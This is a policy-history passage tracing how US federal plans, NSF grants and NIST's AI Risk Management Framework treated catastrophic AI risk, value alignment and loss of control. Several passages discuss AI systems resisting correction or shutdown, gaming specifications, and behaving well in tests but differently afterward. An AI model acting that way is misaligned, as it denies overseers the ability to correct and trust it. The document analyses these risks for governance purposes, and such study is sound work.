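The US government wrote about self-improving AI in 2016, two years before the EU's expert group did. That year the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* to guide federal research. The plan included a short passage on long-term safety with four research tasks. The council reprinted the passage word for word in 2019, then replaced it in 2023 with one that named existential risk but dropped the tasks. A federal grant programme for AI safety also began in 2023 with help from a private donor, but few of its first projects had an evident connection to catastrophic risk.

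### Ninety-three words in the 2016 plan

The council set out seven strategies for federally funded research and concentrated on work that industry was unlikely to pay for. In Strategy 3, on ethics, law and society, it quoted two sentences that it attributed to the 2015 "robust and beneficial" letter. Those sentences concern the need to decide what good behaviour means in each application and don't address control of very capable systems.

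Strategy 4, on safety and security, called for "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy" AI. The council gave four reasons why this is hard:

- AI systems often work in environments too complex to test exhaustively.
- A system that keeps learning after deployment may become hard to predict.
- The goals in the program may not match what the programmer intended.
- People respond to a system in different ways, which can affect its safety.

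Russell and colleagues had illustrated the same mismatch of goals with their vacuum cleaner example, so the general text already included part of the researchers' agenda. The council then listed five areas for more investment: explainability, trust, verification and validation, security against attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value ...".

This last area got a single paragraph of 93 words, about half of one per cent of the plan. In it, the council wrote that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which the software makes substantial changes to itself. It asked for research on four things:

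- self-monitoring architectures, which check that a system still behaves in line with its designers' original goals;
- confinement strategies, which prevent the release of a system while people are evaluating it;
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users value or intend;
- value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification.

The first and last of these tasks respond to a worry that the EU group would later put in footnote 20 of its draft, that a system may not keep its values as it improves itself. But the council did not say what might happen if it lost them. In Strategy 4, the word "catastrophic" appears only in a footnote, in the title of a survey of responses to AGI risk. The same footnote cites the research agenda of Russell and colleagues and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. As with the 2015 open letter, readers could find the reason for concern only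 in the cited documents.

The shutdown argument was missing too, although the White House had received it. In 2016 its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for views on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, reprinted extracts from the answers in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Nick Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed four "shovel ready" topics: scalable oversight, reward hacking, value learning and interruptibility. Interruptibility means removing an algorithm's incentive to resist human interference, so that people can halt even a very capable system in an emergency.

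The plan mentions value learning by name, but not interruptibility. The closest it comes is in the paragraph on trust, where the council observed that people tend to trust systems that are "recoverable", meaning that the user can regain control when desired. Its example of a widely trusted system was the manual controls of a vehicle. Those controls do not resist the driver, so the example leaves out the difficulty Bostrom had raised, that an AI system might have reason to resist human control.

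The plan does not record who asked for the paragraph on long-term safety, but Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force behind the plan, knew the subject well. He was then head of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, and in 2007 had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction.

The paragraph made up only half of one per cent of the plan, but the plan also had to cover hardware, datasets, language processing and the workforce. The paragraph had its own heading as one of five areas in its strategy, and its tasks were specific enough that an agency could have built a call for proposals around them.

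### The same policies either way

Alongside the plan, the White House published a policy report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It got more press attention than the plan, according to the Computing Research Association's article *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference* (2016). In the extracts that MIRI reprinted, the council's Committee on Technology was much more explicit about the danger than the research plan was. The committee described a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape human understanding and control, leaving people "extinct at worst".

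The committee nevertheless concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also thought that whether or not the fears were justified, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term, addressing the security, privacy and safety risks of existing AI and investing in research on longer-term capabilities. The committee allowed that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but did not want this concern to be the main driver of policy.

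The committee took the accident framing further than Amodei and colleagues had, by applying their reasoning about research to government policy as a whole. If the committee was right, a plan loses little by leaving out catastrophe, because ordinary safety work prepares for it anyway. That is plausible for work such as verification, which is useful for both braking systems and superintelligent systems, but much less plausible for measures that would be hard to justify without the fear of catastrophe, such as confining a system during evaluation.

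The committee did take an interest in another such measure, watching for warning signs, and had asked researchers how the government could recognise that general AI was approaching. Some suggested looking for success at broader and less structured tasks. Others suggested looking for a single method that could do what had previously required several, or for progress on transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned for one purpose to many others. President Obama made a similar point in an interview with *Wired*, where he thought it prudent to look for benchmarks of general intelligence so that a later generation could "see it coming".

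At least two of these signs had arguably appeared by May 2023. In that year's research plan, the council described foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of unlabelled data and can then adapt to fields as different as law, healthcare and science. It wrote that some had skills that "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". But in that passage it asked for research on fabricated answers, bias, adversarial attacks, explanation and privacy, and did not mention the warning signs of 2016.

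The responses to OSTP's request help explain why the committee took this position. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, wanted funding for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It also wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that loss of control of AI was "no different from" loss of control of other autonomous systems. Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, endorsed work on all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a way to build "better and safer real-world products". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He argued that officials should avoid alarming language about the risk because nobody could quantify it.

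Bostrom, AAAI and Google could all support research on reward hacking while disagreeing about why it mattered. MIRI, one of the organisations most worried about extinction, called the White House report "very promising" because the report acknowledged the debate and recommended research. In effect, people worried about catastrophe gained a place in the research agenda and accepted, at least for now, that policy would pay them little attention.

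### Two revisions

The first Trump administration revised the plan in 2019. In a letter introducing the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), the White House technology official Michael Kratsios reported that none of the nearly 50 organisations and individuals who commented had asked to remove any strategy. A common request was for more attention to trustworthy AI, including fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency.

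The council responded with a new opening to Strategy 4, titled "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems". Most of it is about attackers, who can use misleading inputs to make an AI system do the wrong thing, corrupt the data it learns from, or get it to reveal private information. The council also looked briefly at longer-term concerns, calling for methods for the "containment" of AI that would keep pace with its capability, and better ways to test "increasingly powerful systems".

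The long-term paragraph followed a few pages later, unchanged. Its share of the text fell to about 0.35 per cent because the document had grown. The list of what agencies had begun under Strategy 4 since 2016 contained guidance on automated vehicles, three research programmes on attacks against AI systems, and a Defense Department commitment to lead in military ethics and AI safety. Nothing on the list was about confinement, value learning or self-modifying systems, so after three years the council had no work to report under the long-term paragraph.

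The Biden administration's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, from the National Science and Technology Council, completely rewrote Strategy 4. The council now named "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", which could come about "through self-modifying AI or other means". It also added the risk that society becomes so entangled with AI that large-scale problems follow, and specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task people wanted. The council wrote that these risks were difficult to quantify and needed more research.

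| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in Strategy 4 | Own heading, on long-term safety and value alignment | Same | Last paragraph under "Building Safe AI" |
| Danger | Self-improving systems; no harm described | Same | Existential risk from AGI; deep dependence on AI; specification gaming |
| Research requested | Four specific tasks | Same four | "Additional research" |
| Length | 93 words | 93 words | 89 words |
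| Share of the plan | About 0.5% | About 0.35% | About 0.3% |

The sentence on existential risk takes up 21 of the 89 words. It helped officials who wanted to justify spending on that risk, since it described the danger more plainly than the earlier editions had. But the 2016 edition gave more guidance to an official writing a call for proposals, because the later edition's phrase "additional research" could mean almost anything, including a literature review.

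The council may have had a good reason to drop the four tasks, since they reflected ideas from 2016 about programs that rewrite their own code, while the systems that worried people in 2023 were large language models. But it could have replaced them with newer tasks, as it did elsewhere in Strategy 4, where it asked for formal verification, new programming languages and ways to test systems made of many parts. In the part on security, it listed metrics for "goal alignment" among the open questions, but didn't explain the term or connect it to the long-term risks.

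In 2016 and 2019 the council listed mismatched goals among the ordinary difficulties of building safe AI. In 2023 it grouped them with long-term risks that are hard to quantify. This was an odd way to treat specification gaming, because engineers could already study it. They could count how often an office-cleaning robot like the one in Amodei and colleagues' paper switches off its cameras.

Strategy 1 of the same plan made scalable general-purpose AI a goal of federal research, as the 2019 edition had. In another chapter, the council named an existential risk from AGI, but it did not discuss whether progress towards general-purpose systems should depend on progress in addressing that risk.

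### Whether money followed

The plans could not direct any money. In the 2016 edition, the council explained that it was not setting research agendas for individual agencies, which would keep their own priorities and budgets. The plan's paragraph on long-term safety should therefore be judged by what the agencies chose to fund.

The clearest case is a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of university research. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals in February 2023, three months before the new plan came out. It offered $20 million over two years, for about nine projects a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million.

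NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and Good Ventures, a foundation associated with it. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The government had to pay the remaining $7.5 million or so a year. According to the first plan, the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. $7.5 million would have been about 0.7 per cent of that, and presumably a smaller share of the 2023 total.

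The initiative seems to owe more to the donor than to the national plan. *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announced the call "after a year of negotiation" and described Open Philanthropy's support as essential. A delighted reader cited an estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on AI safety in 2020. The comparison holds only if the $20 million funded the same kind of research, which depended on what NSF asked for and which applicants it chose.

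NSF's call required applicants to define safety in plain English, state the assumptions about the environment under which a system would be safe, and show that the guarantee held in rigorous tests. Russell and colleagues had described this form of proof. NSF also tried to cover the case where the requirement itself is wrong by listing "competently achieving unintended objectives" as undesirable behaviour. It suggested that researchers might need to inspect a model's internal logic to find behaviour that external testing would miss, which is a sensible response to the worry that a system could behave well in a test and differently afterwards.

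NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy. This rule gave some protection against safety-washing, because applicants could not simply relabel ordinary work on better AI as safety research. Another reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that the rule would still allow research that made models more capable in other ways. NSF also excluded work on securing systems against adversaries, which defence and intelligence agencies were already funding in 2019.

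The programme description does not mention AGI, existential risk or loss of control. It refers to extreme events, tail risks and "unknown unknowns", which could mean anything from a catastrophe to a self-driving car in unusual weather. Researchers could apply whether they worried about catastrophe or had never thought about it.

On 31 October 2023 NSF announced the first eleven projects, worth $10.9 million. Going by NSF's summaries, four concerned robots, vehicles or other autonomous systems. Two were about guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and two dealt with unfamiliar data or environments. One was mainly about electric power systems, and the other two were about generative AI.

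How many of these bear on catastrophic risk depends on the standard. Only one, at Harvard, had the long term in its title. Its researchers planned mathematical assurances and fail-safes to stop systems like ChatGPT from straying from their intended behaviour. A more generous count would add two others:

- A project at UCLA and the University of Illinois aimed to verify constraints on AI-generated sequences. NSF listed alignment with human values among its benefits, next to preventing bias and building public trust.
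- A project at Virginia Tech and Berkeley aimed to keep AI-controlled power systems safe during rare events. The collapse of a power grid could be a catastrophe even if the AI involved were quite simple.

NSF's announcement did not give the size of each award, but NSF capped each project at $1.5 million. On the strict count, at most $1.5 million of the $10.9 million went to work with an evident connection to catastrophic risk. On the generous count, at most $4.5 million did.

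Someone who accepts the argument of Amodei and colleagues would put the figure much higher, because a method for recognising unfamiliar data, or a monitor that steps in when a robot is about to do harm, might also work on far more capable systems. The summaries are too short to rule this out. But none of the eleven describes research on a system that has a reason to avoid correction, and a monitor built for a household robot is least likely to work on that kind of system.

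Another award supported by the partnership fits the general pattern. NSF is providing up to $400,000 until July 2027 for a project that will test its methods on small-scale autonomous vehicles. The programme's second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

### The Action Plan and the missing successor

The second Trump administration returned to the subject in July 2025 with the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a passage on breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, and control here means keeping a system within the limits people set. The White House reasoned that developers often cannot explain why an advanced model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence and other settings where lives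 are at stake.

It recommended a research programme on all three subjects, led by the Defense Department's research agency DARPA with help from NSF and the Commerce Department. It also recommended holding an event where academics would test AI systems for weaknesses, and giving the three subjects priority in a new edition of the national research plan.

In its 2023 paragraph, the council named the worst danger but not the research needed to address it. In this passage, the White House named the research and the agencies, but the danger it described was that the armed forces would be unable to make full use of AI. The later version may well be more useful to a scientist who worries about loss of control, because interpretability research can help with both problems. The risk is that a programme justified by military needs will stop once models are predictable enough for military use, which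 could be well short of what a more capable system would require.

There is little public sign that the passage led to anything in its first year. Soon after the Action Plan appeared, NSF promised initiatives on access to computing power and on its AI research institutes, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026 and counted seven with a completed public output, 54 partly implemented, nine in progress and 33 that could not be verified from public sources.

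Its written assessment covers data centres, exports, model evaluations and a $400 million network of automated laboratories. NSF is contributing $380 million to the network, which is 19 times the budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The assessment mentions neither interpretability research nor a new research plan. Some DARPA work may be secret, so these omissions are weak evidence that nothing happened.

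Work on a successor to the 2023 plan had begun before the Action Plan. On 29 April 2025 the government asked the public how to rewrite the Biden edition to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI". The new plan was to cover three to five years, and the request listed its aims as innovation, economic and national security, human flourishing and American dominance, but not safety. *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, a page from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 333 responses.

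One of the responses, ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), observed that the plan had "always reflected the priorities of the administration". ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, wanted the new edition to make "unlocking AI" its guiding goal. The observation is true of the plans in general, but the paragraph on long-term safety is a partial exception, because Obama's officials wrote it and Trump's reprinted it. The reprint appeared under the name of Michael Kratsios, who became director of OSTP in the second Trump administration and so had charge of the new edition.

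Meanwhile, the White House set its research priorities in other documents. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that AI and quantum computing led the list for the 2027 budget. The White House had issued another list, for 2028, by the time it published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) in August 2026. The new AI research plan had apparently still not come out. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted on 20 August that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", most likely this one. If so, the latest edition was then still the 2023 one, which the administration had asked the public to help rewrite more than a year earlier.

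## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Between the 2019 and 2023 editions of the research plan, the US government also wrote guidance for organisations that build and use AI. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress gave this job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST wrote a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI and making AI more trustworthy. It published a concept paper in December 2021, two drafts in 2022 and version 1.0 in January 2023.

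In the concept paper, NIST wrote about catastrophic risks to society and the alignment of increasingly powerful AI. It left that passage out of its first draft, and several researchers asked NIST to restore it. In the next draft, NIST instead added a sentence advising organisations to stop developing and deploying an AI system when catastrophic risks are present. That sentence is still in the framework, but NIST did not define catastrophic risk there or set a level of risk at which to stop.

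### Seven characteristics and four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant for organisations of any size and in any sector. It defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Trustworthy AI, in this framework, has seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps doing so. NIST treats this as the base for the other six.
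- Safe: under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully.
- Accountable and transparent: people can find out how the system was built and used, and who answers for it.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means.
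- Privacy-enhanced: it protects people's control over their data and identity.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST defines reliability, following an international standard, as the ability "to perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. The robot vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping its dirt would meet this definition. Elsewhere, NIST asks organisations to be able to switch off systems whose behaviour is inconsistent with their intended use. That covers the vacuum cleaner, but it helps only if somebody notices the behaviour and the switch works.

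The practical part of the framework consists of four functions:

- Govern: set up policies, training and clear responsibility for AI risk.
- Map: work out what the system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong, then make an initial decision about whether to go ahead.
- Measure: test the system against the seven characteristics, before deployment and regularly afterwards.
- Manage: decide what to do about each risk. The options include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it.

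NIST divides the four functions into 72 outcomes, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented". Organisations can choose which outcomes to pursue. They also choose how much risk to accept, because NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST reasoned that acceptable risk depends on the use, the organisation and the law, which is true of most systems the framework covers.

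### The passage in the concept paper

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) cited long-term, improbable, high-impact effects as an example of why AI risk is unusually hard to manage. For scenarios that could bring "catastrophic risks to society", it recommended considering both the aggregate risk from individually unlikely effects and "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems".

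Companies apply the framework one at a time, so they can miss aggregate risk. Suppose 200 companies each run an AI system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the chances are independent. A company that examines only its own system would find a remote risk, but the chance of at least one disaster among all 200 systems that year is about 18 per cent.

The point about alignment was close to the researchers' original worry. Unlike the OECD in its principles, NIST connected the problem to increasing capability, but it did not explain what might happen if alignment failed.

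NIST dropped the whole passage from the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, published on 17 March 2022. It still mentioned large-scale harm to the financial system or global supply chains, and risks that might grow as AI systems evolve. It also kept the idea that some risks are unacceptable, and wrote that the question in those cases is whether the system should be designed, developed or deployed at all, rather than how to manage the risk better. NIST did not explain the deletion in the draft, stating only in general terms that it had incorporated the feedback it received.

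### What the comments asked for

Six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Anthony Barrett of its Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, noticed that the passage was missing. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) asked NIST to adapt or restore it. They pointed to large models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which can underpin applications in many sectors. A weakness in one such model could cause failures in several high-stakes fields at once. This route to catastrophe fits the accident framing well because it requires neither superintelligence nor a system that resists correction.

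Barrett and colleagues also cited a precedent in NIST's guide to risk assessment for information systems, which already had a scale whose top rating included a "catastrophic adverse effect". Schuett and Anderljung (2022), writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, cited the same scale in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. They considered catastrophic risk to society the most important omission from the draft. They too wanted NIST to restore the old passage, and they proposed a new guiding principle on aligning AI with human values and intentions. They thought it would be most practical to ask organisations to align systems with the intentions of users or operators, since human values are harder to turn into a requirement.

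Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had also urged NIST, before it wrote the concept paper, to account properly for risks to society. In *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, Chaudhari used COVID-19 as a warning about failing to prepare for unlikely events. Richard Mallah represented the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter, at NIST's workshop in March 2022. According to Barrett and colleagues, he observed that dealing with a risk early increases the benefits and reduces the costs of managing it, a point that applies to ordinary project risks as well as to extinction.

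NIST also heard from people with different priorities. The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties organisation, wanted communities affected by AI to be key decision-makers throughout a system's life instead of having a "consultative" role. This does not conflict with attention to catastrophe, but it was one of many demands that a single general framework had to meet.

The published drafts make it possible to check what happened to the main requests.

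| Request | Result in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Restore the passage on catastrophic risk and alignment (Barrett and colleagues; Schuett and Anderljung) | Not restored, but NIST added the sentence on stopping |
| Stop contrasting adaptation to new risks with listing known ones (Barrett and colleagues) | NIST deleted the contrast |
| Add a principle on alignment with human values and intentions (Schuett and Anderljung) | Not added |
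| Treat misuse and abuse as a separate characteristic (Schuett and Anderljung) | Not added, but NIST put "abuse or misuse" into the text on security |
| Recommend internal audits of how well the framework is working (Schuett and Anderljung) | No audit function, but people who did not build a system should help to assess it |
| Update the framework often, for example every two years (Schuett and Anderljung) | A formal review by 2028 |

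Barrett and colleagues' second request concerned NIST's statement that the framework would respond to new risks "rather than enumerating all known risks in advance". They objected that adapting as you go is inadequate for known hazards whose effects would be irreversible. NIST removed the words they objected to but did not adopt their reasoning.

The request for a principle on alignment failed most clearly. The concept paper had been about whether AI systems themselves would be aligned as they became more powerful. In version 1.0, NIST instead wrote that responsible practices can help to align "decisions about AI system design, development, and uses" with intended aims and values, which is about the conduct of the people who make AI.

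The timing suggests that the comments had some effect. The word "catastrophic" was absent in March, researchers asked for it in April, and it was back in the second draft, which NIST published on 18 August. But NIST did not return to the language the researchers had proposed. The new sentence seems to combine their concern with the March draft's remark that some systems should perhaps not exist, and it has an instruction about what to do in place of their explanation of the risk.

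### The stop clause

In version 1.0, the sentence concerns AI systems with "unacceptable negative risk levels", such as when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". In such cases, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently.

Read literally, this clause is very strict. It covers development as well as deployment, so a company would have to stop training a dangerous model even if it had no plans to release it. The threshold is also lower for catastrophe than for the other two examples, because significant impacts must be imminent and severe harms must be occurring, whereas a catastrophic *risk* only has to be present. A one-in-a-million chance of mass death is a catastrophic risk, so a company that followed the clause literally might have to stop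 work on any model for which it could not rule out such a chance.

NIST presumably did not intend this, but the clause gives no probability, number of deaths or amount of damage that would show what it did intend. NIST's older guide to risk assessment doesn't help, because its rating for severe or catastrophic effects also includes major financial loss and life-threatening injuries to individuals. By that standard, a faulty medical device could present a catastrophic risk. A company could therefore apply the clause to a great many systems or to none, and defend either choice.

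In NIST's August 2022 draft, the clause applied "in some cases" where a system presented "the highest risk". The final version of January 2023 improves on this wording, since some system in a company's portfolio always has the highest risk, even if all of them are harmless. But it is arguably weaker about when work may resume, because organisations must wait only until they can sufficiently *manage* the risks, rather than *mitigate* them. NIST's own options for managing a risk include transferring it to someone else and accepting it. The word "sufficiently" counts against such a generous reading, but the organisation decides what is sufficient.

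The clause is easy to miss because it appears in Part 1, which discusses how to think about risk, rather than among the 72 outcomes in Part 2 that organisations are supposed to work through. Those outcomes include deciding whether development or deployment should proceed and having a way to deactivate a system, but none of them contains the word "catastrophic".

Most importantly, the organisation applies the clause to itself. It decides whether a catastrophic risk is present, whether that risk is unacceptable and when work can resume. It does not have to report the decision to anyone, and NIST cannot penalise it for a bad one. NIST acknowledged the general problem that using the framework alone will not provide the right incentives.

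Those incentives are worst for the largest risks. Suppose a company worth $100 billion estimates that its model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose at most its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million a year, a hundredth of that. If it sets its risk tolerance by what it stands to lose, it will accept far more risk than the public would.

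NIST asks organisations to consider harm to society and the planet, but it also recommends adding AI risk to the system a company already uses for its other risks. In notes on NIST's March draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade saw a conflict between the two. McClean pointed out that company risk programmes exist to identify risks to the company, so adding AI to them would probably limit the assessment to harm to the company and leave out harm to other people. NIST kept the recommendation in version 1.0.

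### A hiring tool and a frontier model

The framework works much better for some systems than for others. A company would follow the same steps for software that ranks job applicants as for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

| Step | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Map the purpose and setting | Ranking applicants for particular jobs, under existing employment law | Almost any task, for customers the company may never meet |
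| Estimate the likelihood and size of harms | Past hiring decisions, complaints and incident reports | Reports of smaller incidents, but no record of catastrophes |
| Measure | Error rates and shortlisting rates for different groups | Reliability, robustness and response times, with no specific measure of loss of control |
| Set a risk tolerance | Law and established practice offer a starting point | The company chooses |
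| Manage | Correct the tool, go back to human screening or withdraw it | Stop if the company concludes that a catastrophic risk is present |

NIST recommends useful measurements for the hiring tool, including false positives (unsuitable applicants it shortlists), false negatives (suitable applicants it rejects) and results broken down by segments of the data. If the tool shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20 and 12 per cent, and the women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's. NIST does not say whether that ratio is acceptable, but it tells organisations to follow any existing rules. American regulators adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign. The company can investigate, adjust the tool and measure again.

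Even here, the number comes from outside the framework. NIST supplies a procedure, which works because employment law, statistics and decades of experience supply the rest. This is a sensible way to write guidance for every industry, but it leaves a gap when an industry has no such body of experience.

For the frontier model, the company could start with the outcome on safety, which requires evidence that the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance and that the system can "fail safely". NIST's suggested metrics cover reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and how quickly people respond to failures. The company might show that its staff can cut off access to the model within 30 seconds. That would help after many kinds of accident, but tests of a stop button give little information about a model that has a reason to avoid being stopped.

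NIST acknowledged that some risks cannot be measured and warned that this does not make them low. It asked organisations to document these risks and consider ways of tracking them. It also warned that laboratory results may differ from behaviour in the real world. It conceded that a framework of this kind may not yet be "readily applicable" in some contexts where nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable.

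These caveats are honest, but they also let a company complete the exercise without learning much. For the hiring tool, it would produce a set of rates and a plan to improve them. For the frontier model's worst risks, it could write that no accepted measure exists, record a risk tolerance it chose itself, and continue. Schuett and Anderljung warned in 2022 that organisations might engage only superficially with unlikely, high-impact risks and implement the framework in a "box-ticking fashion".

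### Attempts to build on the clause

NIST expected others to supplement the framework with *profiles*, which adapt it to a particular sector, use or technology (NIST gives hiring as an example). Several people tried to provide the missing guidance on catastrophic risk by writing profiles.

The Berkeley researchers began before NIST finished version 1.0. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management: Towards Standards Addressing AI Catastrophic Risks* (Barrett, Hendrycks et al., 2022, revised February 2023) made recommendations that NIST or users of the framework could adopt. It called for developers to look for unintended uses and misuses of a system, include factors that could lead to catastrophe in their assessments, and report on those factors. It also proposed a profile for general-purpose AI.

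UC Berkeley's (2022) comment on the August draft listed three earlier submissions, which means the group had written to NIST at every stage since September 2021.

In November 2023 Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the profile for general-purpose AI, which explains what each of NIST's outcomes should mean for the developer of a large model. On risk tolerance, NIST asks organisations only to determine and document their own, while the Berkeley profile tells developers to set thresholds that would prevent unacceptable risks, and cites the stop clause in support. On the likelihood and magnitude of impacts, the profile tells developers to check whether the model could have catastrophic effects. The stop clause therefore gave outsiders something to build on, but a university centre has even less power than NIST to make a company follow its advice, and developers still have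 to choose the thresholds.

NIST returned to the subject when President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 led it to write a profile of its own. The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) identifies twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- access to information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
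- confabulation, meaning confident false statements
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes excessive trust in AI
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security, which includes help with cyberattacks
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
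- problems with components from other suppliers

The profile lists risks alphabetically, so CBRN weapons come first. Their inclusion is a substantial change from version 1.0 of the framework, which did not mention them. Companies that use the profile have a specific potential cause of mass death to investigate, and they can ask experts to test whether a model gives dangerous help.

The profile's list of risks does not include loss of control. NIST focused on risks for which evidence already existed and set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That rule is defensible for an agency whose work is measurement, but it meant the profile could not cover a danger until some evidence of it had appeared. This is a poor rule for dangers whose first clear evidence might be a disaster.

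The profile moved the stop clause from the background discussion in version 1.0 to a list of suggested actions. One of these is to make a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable negative risk. Such a plan is more useful than a general statement that work should cease, because it can settle in advance who gives the order and who carries it out. NIST again left each organisation to decide what level of risk is unacceptable. Its web page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), describes the profile's actions as a matter of what best fits an organisation's "goals and priorities".

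### The revision ordered in 2025

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also instructed NIST to revise the framework. According to NIST's notice above the online text, the changes include removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

Version 1.0 contains less of this material than the instruction suggests, and it never uses the terms "misinformation" or "climate change". It does make diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility one of the categories under the govern function, and it recommends teams with varied backgrounds because they may notice risks that others miss. Another outcome covers the environmental impact of training AI models. The generative AI profile covers false information and environmental effects more directly, so the instruction would affect the profile more if NIST applied it there.

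The instruction as NIST reports it does not mention catastrophic risk. If NIST follows it narrowly, it will keep the stop clause and mainly cut the social content that made trustworthy AI broader than product safety. The March 2022 cut, by contrast, removed the most extreme risk but kept the attention to bias and fairness. But a revision also lets officials change any other sentence, and a single undefined reference to catastrophe would be easy to delete.

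In August 2026 the notice still listed a revised version as "in progress", and NIST does not appear to have published one since. NIST is changing its vocabulary in other work. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft report about "Super Intelligence (SI)" for people who design, deploy or govern "SI systems". The report covers attacks on machine learning systems, including AI agents, and defences against them. NIST is thus using "super intelligence" for ordinary security work, so the term is no longer a good sign that a document deals with loss of control.

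### Whether any of it is binding

The framework remains voluntary under federal law, but NIST guidance can become the basis of binding rules. Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022) gave the example of New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies. A government can also make guidance binding on its suppliers by writing it into contracts. NIST encouraged this in 2022 by inviting advice on applying the framework to procurement, but the invitation did not require any agency to buy only from companies that follow the framework.

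Some states have given the framework legal weight. A 2025 Texas AI law gives companies a defence in certain cases if they find a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. This encourages companies to use the profile but does not require them to do so.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further. As passed, it required organisations that use high-risk AI to have a risk management programme, and named NIST's framework as one standard for judging whether the programme was reasonable. In 2025 the legislature postponed these duties until June 2026. The act defined high-risk AI by its role in important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would therefore have covered the hiring tool, but would have covered a frontier model only when somebody used it for such a decision, even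 if the model could cause a catastrophe in other ways.

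## The nuclear clause in the declaration on responsible military AI

The February 2023 version of the US government's declaration on military AI included a commitment to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was much more concrete than the catastrophic content that shrank in the EU guidelines, the US research plans and NIST's framework, which was either disputed or vague. The commitment was already US policy and did not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, but no other country publicly endorsed that version. In November 2023 the US government removed the commitment and kept the provisions on testing and deactivation. More than 50 countries eventually endorsed the new version.

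### Twelve guidelines in The Hague

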